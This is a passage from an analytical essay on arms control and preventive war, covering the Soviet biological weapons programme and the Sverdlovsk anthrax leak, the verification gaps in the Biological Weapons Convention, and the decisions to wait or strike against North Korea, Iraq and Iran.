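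A peaceful outcome counts heavily against Russell's forecast but only slightly against Kennedy's. Suppose someone in 1949 was undecided between a 5% and a 95% chance of nuclear war over the next forty years. After forty years without one, that person should be 95% confident in the lower figure. If the choice had been between 5% and 50%, their confidence in the lower figure should rise only to about 66%, because peace was quite likely on either view.

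Kennedy's odds of war in 1962 would not show that Truman should have attacked the Soviet Union, however. An attack in 1948 would certainly have killed very large numbers of people, while war in 1962 was only a possibility. The attack would also have left a hostile Soviet Union whose scientists knew a bomb could work, so the United States would have had to occupy the country or be ready to bomb it again every few years.

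## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and then built the world's largest biological weapons programme. American officials suspected a violation by 1980, but American and British leaders did not confront the Soviet leadership with detailed evidence until a defector supplied it about ten years later. Nuclear tests had been easier to detect. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days. But a laboratory making germ weapons can look much like one making vaccines, and observers of AI projects face a similar difficulty.

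Before governments can respond together to a secret violation, they need to notice it (detection), establish what happened and who was responsible (attribution), and have some consequence to impose (penalty). A problem with any of these can cause delay, but each needs a different remedy. For example, better satellites don't help governments that already know about a violation but have never agreed how to respond.

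### A ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which Italy broke in Ethiopia, banned only the use of gas and germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, also bans possessing biological weapons. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it, justifies both the kind and the amount. Members had to destroy any weapons they already had or divert them to peaceful uses.

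Whether a laboratory is breaking the Convention therefore depends on its purpose. It may grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the same equipment can serve both purposes. Inspectors would have had to infer intentions from quantities, buildings and records. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, and the United States did not insist because President Nixon had decided in 1969 to give up biological weapons, which his government considered of little military use. Once the treaty was in force, British and American officials felt they could spend less on biological defence, which probably made them less likely to notice a violation.

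A member that suspects another of a violation can request consultations or, under Article VI, ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), notes that members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself, and the Convention sets no penalty for violations. The veto mattered more here than in the Baruch Plan because other states could not inspect a Soviet laboratory without Soviet permission, and a veto spared the Soviet Union from having to refuse an official investigation.

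### Biopreparat

The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme just as it was promising to give it up. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat's real task was to manage a secret programme, code-named Ferment, to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

The armed forces had their own laboratories. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later inspections, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Biopreparat was at the edge of the programme, where it supplied expertise and a respectable appearance. A review quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the workforce at up to 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992, which may be the total for the whole period rather than the number at any one time.

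In a review of the standard history by Milton Leitenberg, Raymond Zilinskas and Jens Kuhn, Seth Carus (2014) calls the programme possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War. He also points out that people outside Russia know little about the weapons themselves, including how the Soviet armed forces meant to use them. This makes it hard to say how much danger other countries were in while they waited.

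Soviet leaders may have believed that the United States was cheating too. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas argue that American intelligence spread false stories about secret American weapons work after Nixon had closed the real programme, and that Soviet officials seem to have expanded part of their own programme in response. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to show that it had stopped.

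### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Ural Mountains. Anthrax mainly infects grazing animals, but people can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat, or by breathing in spores. The outbreak could have been natural if the victims had eaten infected meat, but a laboratory was the likely source if they had breathed in a cloud of spores in the middle of a city.

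Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. American agencies said that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, while Soviet officials blamed meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors brought detailed figures to the United States. They attributed 79 of the 96 cases to eating meat and 17 to skin contact, and said that 64 people had died, all of whom had eaten the meat.

Western scientists disagreed about whom to believe. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues attended the doctors' presentations and found their case plausible but in need of more evidence. The scientists had some reason to distrust American accusations. The Reagan administration had accused Soviet-backed forces in South-East Asia of attacking people with a toxin known as "yellow rain", and Meselson had helped show that the samples were bee droppings full of pollen. The newsletter that carried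 Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* also called on the next administration to review such charges. American agencies turned out to be right about Sverdlovsk, but the mistake about yellow rain had made them easier to doubt.

Scientists could not investigate on site until the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes visits in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with relatives, and documented 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

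The team had enough information to map where 66 of the 77 had probably been in the first week of April. Sixty of them were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes for army reservists inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from the laboratory that Monday. The animals in the Soviet account really had been sick, but the same cloud of spores had infected them.

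The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab* quotes Meselson calling the result "definitive proof". The study settled where the spores came from, but did not by itself prove that the Soviet Union had broken the Convention. Officials at the laboratory said they had been developing a vaccine, which the Convention allows, and the study could not establish what work the laboratory had been doing or why the spores had escaped. The best evidence of a violation came from people who had worked in the programme.

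### Defectors and inspections

In January 1984, the United States included biological weapons in a report to Congress on Soviet treaty violations. By then, Britain and the United States had a good deal of intelligence about the programme. But Kelly writes that it took Vladimir Pasechnik's defection to Britain in late 1989 to get senior policymakers' attention. Pasechnik had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and could say what its laboratories were for.

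President George Bush and Margaret Thatcher raised the matter directly with Mikhail Gorbachev instead of taking it to the Security Council. A public quarrel might have weakened Gorbachev at home just as he was ending the Cold War, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint. In 1990 Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat.

The visitors saw four institutes in January 1991. Negotiations over the terms had taken so long that the staff had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Officials closed some laboratories on spurious quarantine grounds, and at one institute they contradicted what their own technical staff had just admitted. In December a Soviet team toured four American sites, found derelict equipment from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a programme in reserve. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director and a member of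 the Soviet side, later moved to the United States and confirmed that the Soviet institutes had deceived their visitors.

In April 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed. He had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 outbreak, and in May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that military work caused it. In September the U.S., U.K. and Russian governments issued a joint statement that began the trilateral process. Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30%. Outsiders could not tell whether the remaining staff were working only on defence.

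Russia also agreed to let British and American experts visit any non-military biological site, and began an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. According to Kelly, the British and American observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on. Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, dates the visits that followed to October 1993 and January 1994. The experts visited four sites and at three found evidence of weapons work since 1975. Russia did not let them into any military site.

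British ministers told Parliament almost nothing about the process. One said in February 1993 that it would be premature to judge Russia's research before the process was complete (Hansard 1993). Another said a year later that the three governments could exchange their findings only in confidence (Hansard 1994). Secrecy may have made it easier for Russia to cooperate, but it also kept the evidence from other members of the Convention, who might have put more pressure on Russia.

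Russia insisted on return visits, but the American drug company Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it admitted a Russian team only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. In October 1994 Russia finally gave an account of its past programme, but it fell well short of what the other two governments expected. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that the American secretary of state never answered. Kelly blames Russian secrecy and fading Western interest, since Western governments had other issues with Russia that they were more likely to settle.

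### The verification protocol

From 1995 members of the Convention negotiated a protocol to add a system for checking compliance. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It had been critical for some time, but Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau report in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that few governments expected it to reject the negotiations as well. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, who argued that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". American drug companies were hostile too, partly because of Pfizer's experience with the Russian visitors.

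Arms Control Wonk's *1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* presents it as ironic that the United States accused Russia of cheating and then blocked a protocol that might have tested the accusation. Kelly's experience suggests that the protocol would not have settled the question. He doubted that any existing procedure could show whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good, because inspectors depend heavily on the host's cooperation and on knowing in advance what to look for. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen 2002) makes a better case for a protocol, arguing that an agreed procedure would have given governments a way to investigate accusations and a legitimate basis for acting together against a proven violator.

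### What held up the response

| Period | What other governments knew | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–79 | Little about the new programme | Poor detection |
| 1980–89 | That an outbreak had occurred, and more and more from intelligence | Disputed attribution |
| 1990–92 | Pasechnik's account, which the first visits supported | No agreed penalty, and reluctance to weaken Gorbachev |
| 1992–2001 | That the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, but not what Russia's military sites were doing | No agreed penalty for keeping the sites closed |

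Bush and Thatcher acted once Pasechnik had given them better evidence, so uncertainty is a good explanation for the delay in the 1980s. But it does not explain why the pressure on Russia faded after 1994, when the evidence was better than ever.

The lack of a penalty may also have mattered earlier than the table suggests, because a government that plans no response has little reason to press for proof. When the United States did penalise Russia, it chose a measure badly suited to the purpose. In April 2002 it refused to certify that Russia was complying with the Convention. As Rissanen notes, this held up an American programme to reduce the threat from Russia's weapons of mass destruction.

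The delay let the Soviet programme grow for another decade, although no one has established that its weapons were used in war. Confronting the Soviet Union in 1980 might have achieved little. The United States was already punishing it for invading Afghanistan, and Kelly thinks inspections would have been inconceivable before Gorbachev's last years in power. Britain and the United States probably had their best chance between 1992 and 1994, when Russia had admitted the violation and needed Western help.

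### What was still unresolved in 2026

The U.S. State Department (2025) judges that Russia still has an offensive programme, having "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. Russia's military sites remain closed to outsiders. The two governments held no talks on the subject in 2024, and the United States imposed further sanctions that May. The department's public report describes building work and gaps in Russia's declarations, neither of which proves that Russia is making weapons. Kelly wrote in 2002 that experts disagreed widely about whether the programme was active, dormant or beyond revival, and no inspection since then has settled the matter.

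The Convention still has no inspectors. Its members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen it, but in December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the group that the treaty provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

According to the encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, Russia is the only state to have used Article VI. In 2022 it asked the Security Council to investigate laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support, and only China voted with it. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry has since cited a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied dangerous diseases. Public health laboratories also study such diseases, so the map does not show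 that Ukraine had a weapons programme.

A 28-year-old researcher at a plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of an infection in the autumn of 2026. By mid-October Russian officials had ruled out pneumonic plague but had not named the cause (The Straits Times, *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery*, 2026). The World Health Organization asked what had killed her and why the authorities had at first monitored nearly 200 of her contacts (Young, *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague*, 2026). The US State Department sent Moscow a formal request for information. No public evidence links the death to weapons, but other governments had no right under the Convention to send anyone to check.

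## North Korea, Iraq and Iran: waiting or striking

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the main treaty on nuclear weapons has inspectors. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), apart from the five nuclear powers it recognises, promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In 1992, fourteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test, inspectors found signs that it was cheating. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor but made a deal instead. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons programmes that no longer existed, and in 2025 it joined Israel in bombing Iran's nuclear plants.

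How much a strike can achieve depends partly on how the target makes its bomb material. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a reactor, which is large and hard to hide or replace. The alternative is to enrich uranium, usually in centrifuges, raising the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7% to about 90%. A government can spread centrifuges over several sites and put them underground. A strike can also change how much a government wants the bomb, which is much harder to measure than damage to buildings.

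### North Korea, 1992–2006

According to a Brookings history (2016), Kim Il Sung, North Korea's first leader, became interested in nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, after what he saw as a Soviet surrender in the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union supplied a small research reactor in 1965, and in the 1980s North Korea built a larger one itself at Yongbyon. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not declare its nuclear material until May 1992.

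North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment. The IAEA analysed samples and found that the plutonium and the waste did not match, which suggested that there was more plutonium than North Korea had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared buildings of a kind that usually holds nuclear waste, partly hidden by newly planted trees. Samples from those buildings could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korean officials blamed the mismatch on waste from an earlier experiment, described the buildings as military, and kept the inspectors out. In March 1993, after the agency had demanded a special inspection, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

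Inspection worked much better in North Korea than it had for Soviet biological weapons. Within a year, other governments knew that North Korea was probably cheating and where to look for proof, but they had much more trouble agreeing on a penalty.

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor, which held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The Clinton administration considered destroying the site with cruise missiles. Philstar (2017), citing a history of the peninsula by the journalist Don Oberdorfer, reports that the Pentagon estimated a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military personnel in its first three months. The estimate did not include civilians, and a quarter of South Korea's population lived in or near Seoul, within reach of North Korean artillery.

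Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, quotes the defence secretary, William Perry, as later saying that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". South Korea had itself considered raiding Yongbyon in 1991. But in April 1994 its defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", according to records published by the National Security Archive.

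A raid might also have missed the most dangerous material. American intelligence agencies believed North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and nobody knew where it was. Cruise missiles could have wrecked the reactor and the reprocessing plant beside it, but North Korea would have entered the war that followed still holding any plutonium it had hidden.

Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and Kim agreed to freeze the programme while the two governments negotiated. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down the Yongbyon reactor, stopped building two larger ones and let inspectors monitor the fuel rods. In return, the United States promised to supply heavy fuel oil every year and arrange the construction of two power reactors less suitable for producing bomb material.

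The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But construction of the power reactors fell years behind schedule, and North Korea secretly bought enrichment equipment from Pakistan. In October 2002 American officials confronted the North Koreans about enrichment and believed they had admitted to it, but North Korea denied making any such admission. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT, and separated the plutonium from the fuel rods. It tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

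The Agreed Framework's critics point out that North Korea cheated on it. Its defenders reply that President George W. Bush's administration gave up a working freeze on plutonium because of an enrichment programme that was still years from producing a bomb. The defenders seem to be right about the timing, since North Korea's first tests used plutonium it recovered after 2002. It is less clear that North Korea would ever have given up its nuclear option, because the agreement postponed the hardest step, a full account of North Korea's past plutonium production, until the new reactors were well under way.

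### Four governments with different fears

The United States, South Korea, Japan and China all said that they did not want a nuclear North Korea, but each had a greater, or at least more immediate, fear. American officials worried about the NPT, about sales of plutonium to other states or terrorists, and later about missiles that could reach American cities. They could therefore contemplate pressure that might bring down the North Korean government, though records at the National Security Archive show they were also concerned that a "starving North Korea" might create a "dangerously chaotic situation".

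South Korea would have suffered most from a war, and would have had to pay to rebuild the North if the North's government had collapsed. From 1998 South Korean presidents tried to reduce the danger through trade and aid, and South Korea agreed to pay for most of the new power reactors. Japan was within range of North Korean missiles and wanted the return of citizens whom North Korean agents had kidnapped. After North Korea admitted the kidnappings in 2002, Japanese leaders found it politically very difficult to offer concessions on anything else.

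China could have applied the most pressure because it supplied much of North Korea's fuel and food. But it feared that if the North Korean government collapsed, refugees would cross into China and American troops might move up to the Chinese border. China opposed sanctions in 1994. After the 2006 nuclear test it voted for them in the United Nations Security Council, but did not enforce them strictly enough to endanger the North Korean government.

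This was only partly a case of buck-passing, because China did not want the United States to solve the problem by force, and South Korea had good reason to fear that it would try. Agreeing on who should act would not have removed their objections to using force.

In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. The country has tested six nuclear devices and built missiles that can probably reach the United States, so attacking it now would be far more dangerous than in 1994. But waiting has avoided a war that could have killed or wounded more than half a million soldiers in three months. Whether waiting was right depends largely on the chance of a nuclear war in Korea in the coming decades, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

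### Osirak and what followed

Iraq bought a research reactor, usually called Osirak or Osiraq, from France in 1975. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it in less than two minutes on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. According to Fuhrmann, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three, four or five bombs and that Israel would have been lost.

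Begin was right to fear Saddam's intentions. Records captured after 2003 show that Saddam told colleagues in March 1979 that a nuclear weapon would let Iraq fight a long conventional war against Israel. He said that if Israel threatened to use its own bomb, Iraq could do the same, and Arab armies could then recover lost territory "at our leisure". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) argues from this that Saddam made a better case for preventive action than Israeli officials could have. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) also concludes that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons mainly for offensive purposes.

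At that meeting, however, Saddam talked about getting one weapon from the Soviet Union, which hardly suggests that he expected his own scientists to build one soon. How much the Osirak reactor would have helped them is disputed. The simplest measure is how much plutonium it could have made in a year if nobody had interfered. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collected the main estimates. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium.

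| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7–8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a later defender of the raid | 25 kg | 2–3 months |

Iraq would have had to divert plutonium in front of French technicians, who were at the reactor constantly and sent daily reports. Reiter calculates that diverting enough for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used extra fuel, which only France could supply and could therefore cut off. After the raid, the French government decided that any fuel it delivered in future would be enriched to 7% instead of 93%, making it much less useful for weapons.

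A former IAEA official, Roger Richter, had less faith in inspection. Iraq had kept inspectors out for several months in 1980, with the excuse that an Iranian air raid had made the site unsafe. Inspectors also failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s, although they regularly visited the complex that housed part of it. But hiding a new laboratory is easier than misusing a reactor that foreign technicians are helping to run, so Reiter's argument is probably stronger.

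After the raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the secret work continued elsewhere.

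Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, uranium enrichment. She describes Iraq's efforts before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). Ten years after the raid, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994. The former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

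Israeli officials usually judge the raid by its outcome. Amos Yadlin, who flew one of the aircraft and later ran Israel's military intelligence, argues in INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* (2018) that later events diverted Saddam's attention and resources, delaying the Iraqi programme much longer than any technical estimate would have predicted. Tamsett argues that the switch to enrichment delayed Iraq long enough that it had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

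Yadlin has a point about the value of time. Delaying a danger by five years allows five more years for a chance event to remove it. In Iraq, the 1991 war stopped the programme, but that war happened because Saddam invaded Kuwait. If he had waited until 1995 to invade, Israel might have faced a nuclear Iraq partly as a result of its own raid. Modern War Institute uses Osirak to illustrate what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a militarily successful attack makes the attacker less safe in the long run.

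Reiter doubts that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid, because its scientists had still not solved several problems of weapon design. On his account, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb very little. The exact delay is uncertain, since some of his evidence comes from the memoirs of Iraqi scientists who contradicted one another. There is much stronger evidence that the secret programme grew after 1981.

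### Delay and motive in other attacks

A raid sets a nuclear programme back, but it can also strengthen the government's motive to build a bomb, and the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose a country is ten years from a bomb at its present level of effort, and a raid destroys three years of work. If effort stays the same, the bomb arrives after thirteen years. If the raid persuades the government to work 50% faster, the bomb arrives after 13 ÷ 1.5, or a little under nine years, which is more than a year earlier than without the raid. In this example, a 30% increase in effort is enough to cancel the delay.

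When a country could build a bomb but has not decided to, the case for striking it depends partly on how a strike would change the chance that it decides to. Suppose that chance is 10% over the next decade. A strike that raises it to 50% makes a nuclear-armed rival five times as likely, even if it also delays any bomb by two years. Estimates of damage to buildings do not include this change in likelihood.

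*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) tries to measure the delay caused by sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It finds that peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks achieved less because they often missed their targets or the attackers did not know where the important ones were. In 1991, for example, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but left others untouched because US officials did not know about them.

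There are only sixteen cases, and very few were peacetime raids. The results also depend on an estimate of how fast each programme would have advanced without an attack, and historians dispute that estimate for Osirak. The attackers also chose their targets. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility and that neither was close to a bomb, so a single raid could do a lot of damage. A similar raid on a country with six well-defended sites would probably achieve less.

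Syria is the best example for advocates of bombing. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar that North Korea had helped to build. Israel did not claim responsibility, which in Yadlin's view let President Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating. Syria bulldozed the site and is not known to have rebuilt its programme before the civil war began in 2011, so Saddam's reaction to Osirak was not inevitable. The Islamic State later captured the area.

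In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the nuclear programme is. A country at an early stage may decide that rebuilding would be too expensive, especially if its foreign supplier loses interest. A country that is halfway to making its own bomb material may either give up or try harder. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has scientists and officials with a stake in continuing, so an attack may lead it to build a bomb sooner. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

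Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the successful strikes came well before any threat was imminent, when international law gives the attacker the least justification. A government that waits for clear evidence of a bomb will find it easier to persuade its allies but may no longer be able to destroy the programme. Yadlin similarly observes that an attacker has to destroy a reactor before it starts running and becomes radioactive.

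Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied why states attack nuclear programs. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009) covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They concluded that how threatening the other country seemed mattered most, and that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not reliably hold states back.

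A history of violent conflict between the two countries was an especially strong predictor. Its coefficient in the version published a year later was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Fox and colleagues got the same figures when they reran the analysis with the original data in 2020, according to a replication record for Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010). But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect could be several times larger or smaller than the central estimate.

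Fuhrmann's case histories seem to conflict with the finding about retaliation. He writes that the United States did not bomb China in the 1960s or North Korea in 1994 partly because the military consequences looked too severe, and that India called off a raid on Pakistan in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. Bush refused to bomb al-Kibar for fear of "severe blowback". The difference may be explained by the data set, which counts serious consideration as well as actual attacks, since fear of retaliation might stop leaders from ordering a strike but not from considering one. General Gary Luck, for instance, warned that if the United States tried "an Osirak" against North Korea, "they will be coming south" (quoted by Reiter).

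### The false alarm of 2003

After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered that the nuclear programme Iraq had hidden after Osirak was far bigger than any foreign intelligence agency had thought. In November 1990 American agencies had judged that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the report of a presidential inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq, the embarrassment of having underestimated the programme strongly influenced their later assessments. In 2002 they reported a nuclear programme that Iraq had already abandoned.

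In October 2002, US intelligence agencies gave policymakers an estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. The Iraq Survey Group's search of the country after the invasion showed that the estimate was wrong on nearly every point.

| | Estimate of October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and could probably have a bomb by the end of the decade | No attempt to restart it after 1991 |
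| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories | No stockpiles and no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably had stocks, possibly as much as 500 tonnes | No substantial stocks and no credible sign of production since 1991 |
| Missiles | Some could fly farther than the United Nations allowed | Correct |

The nuclear estimate relied heavily on Iraq's purchases of strong aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and were made of the same material as those in 81-millimetre rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated this as a cover story. Almost all the information about mobile biological factories came from one Iraqi informant, code-named "Curveball", who had made it up.

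The WMD Commission faulted analysts for letting a reasonable suspicion of Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors for years, become a fixed assumption. As a result, they demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons and interpreted a lack of evidence as successful concealment. The Commission found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but it had no authority to examine how politicians used those conclusions.

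Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. According to the Acronym Institute, Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, assessed in February 2003 that there was no evidence Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction or significant programmes. In early March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. American and British troops invaded less than two weeks later.

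Bush still defended the invasion after the Iraq Survey Group reported. He argued that Saddam might have passed weapons, materials or information to terrorists, and that after the attacks of September 2001 this was "a risk we could not afford to take" (PBS (2004)). The group's head, Charles Duelfer, gave him some support. According to the Arms Control Association, Duelfer testified that Saddam had not abandoned his nuclear ambitions, although Iraq's ability to act on them was decaying.

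Supporters of the war could also argue that Saddam had let the inspectors back in only because an American army was gathering on his border, and that the army could not stay there indefinitely. This was a real constraint, but it did not require an invasion in March. A few more months of inspection would have been a very small burden compared with the war, which killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

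In April 2003, after leaving the NPT, North Korea announced that the invasion of Iraq showed the danger of disarming through inspections and the need for a strong deterrent. It may have wanted a bomb anyway, but the invasion gave it a convincing justification and probably helped anyone in Pyongyang who had argued against a deal.

### Iran before the attacks

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons until the autumn of 2003. Iran went on enriching uranium, which the NPT allows for peaceful purposes under inspection.

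In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and it would also accept closer inspection. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, instead of two or three months.

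President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, objecting that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them one after another. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and had begun to restrict inspections. If both sides had kept to the agreement, the limits on enrichment would have remained in force until 2031. The agreement only postponed the problem, as its critics say, but bombing also only postpones it, and the agreement kept inspectors in place while it lasted.

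In the spring of 2025, American intelligence agencies still believed that Iran's leaders had not decided to build a bomb. Israel's government thought it too risky to wait for that decision. Israel was in much the same position as the declining state in Fearon's model, because Iran could not credibly promise never to take the last step to a weapon.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, dropping very large bombs on an enrichment plant built under a mountain at Fordow. The campaign lasted twelve days and destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants other than the one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

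American estimates of the delay varied widely. Trump said the attacks had "obliterated" the plants. A leaked early Pentagon assessment put the setback at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July that it was one to two years. All these estimates depended on what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that when the bombing started Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran could have moved this material, which fits into a fairly small number of containers.

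The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign. Their strikes hit nuclear facilities, among other places (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, 2026). Braut-Hegghammer wrote in 2011 that some people hoped to control the risks of one strike by striking repeatedly, but she doubted that this could be a lasting solution. The second war had many causes besides the nuclear programme, but it shows that the first campaign had not settled the nuclear issue for either attacker.

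In November 2026 the IAEA still had not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Its confidential report of 13 November said the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant at Isfahan. Diplomats believed the plant was in a network of tunnels there, but the agency did not know its exact location or condition, or whether it contained nuclear material. No one had verified the stock of enriched uranium either, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Six days after the report, at a meeting of the agency's board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

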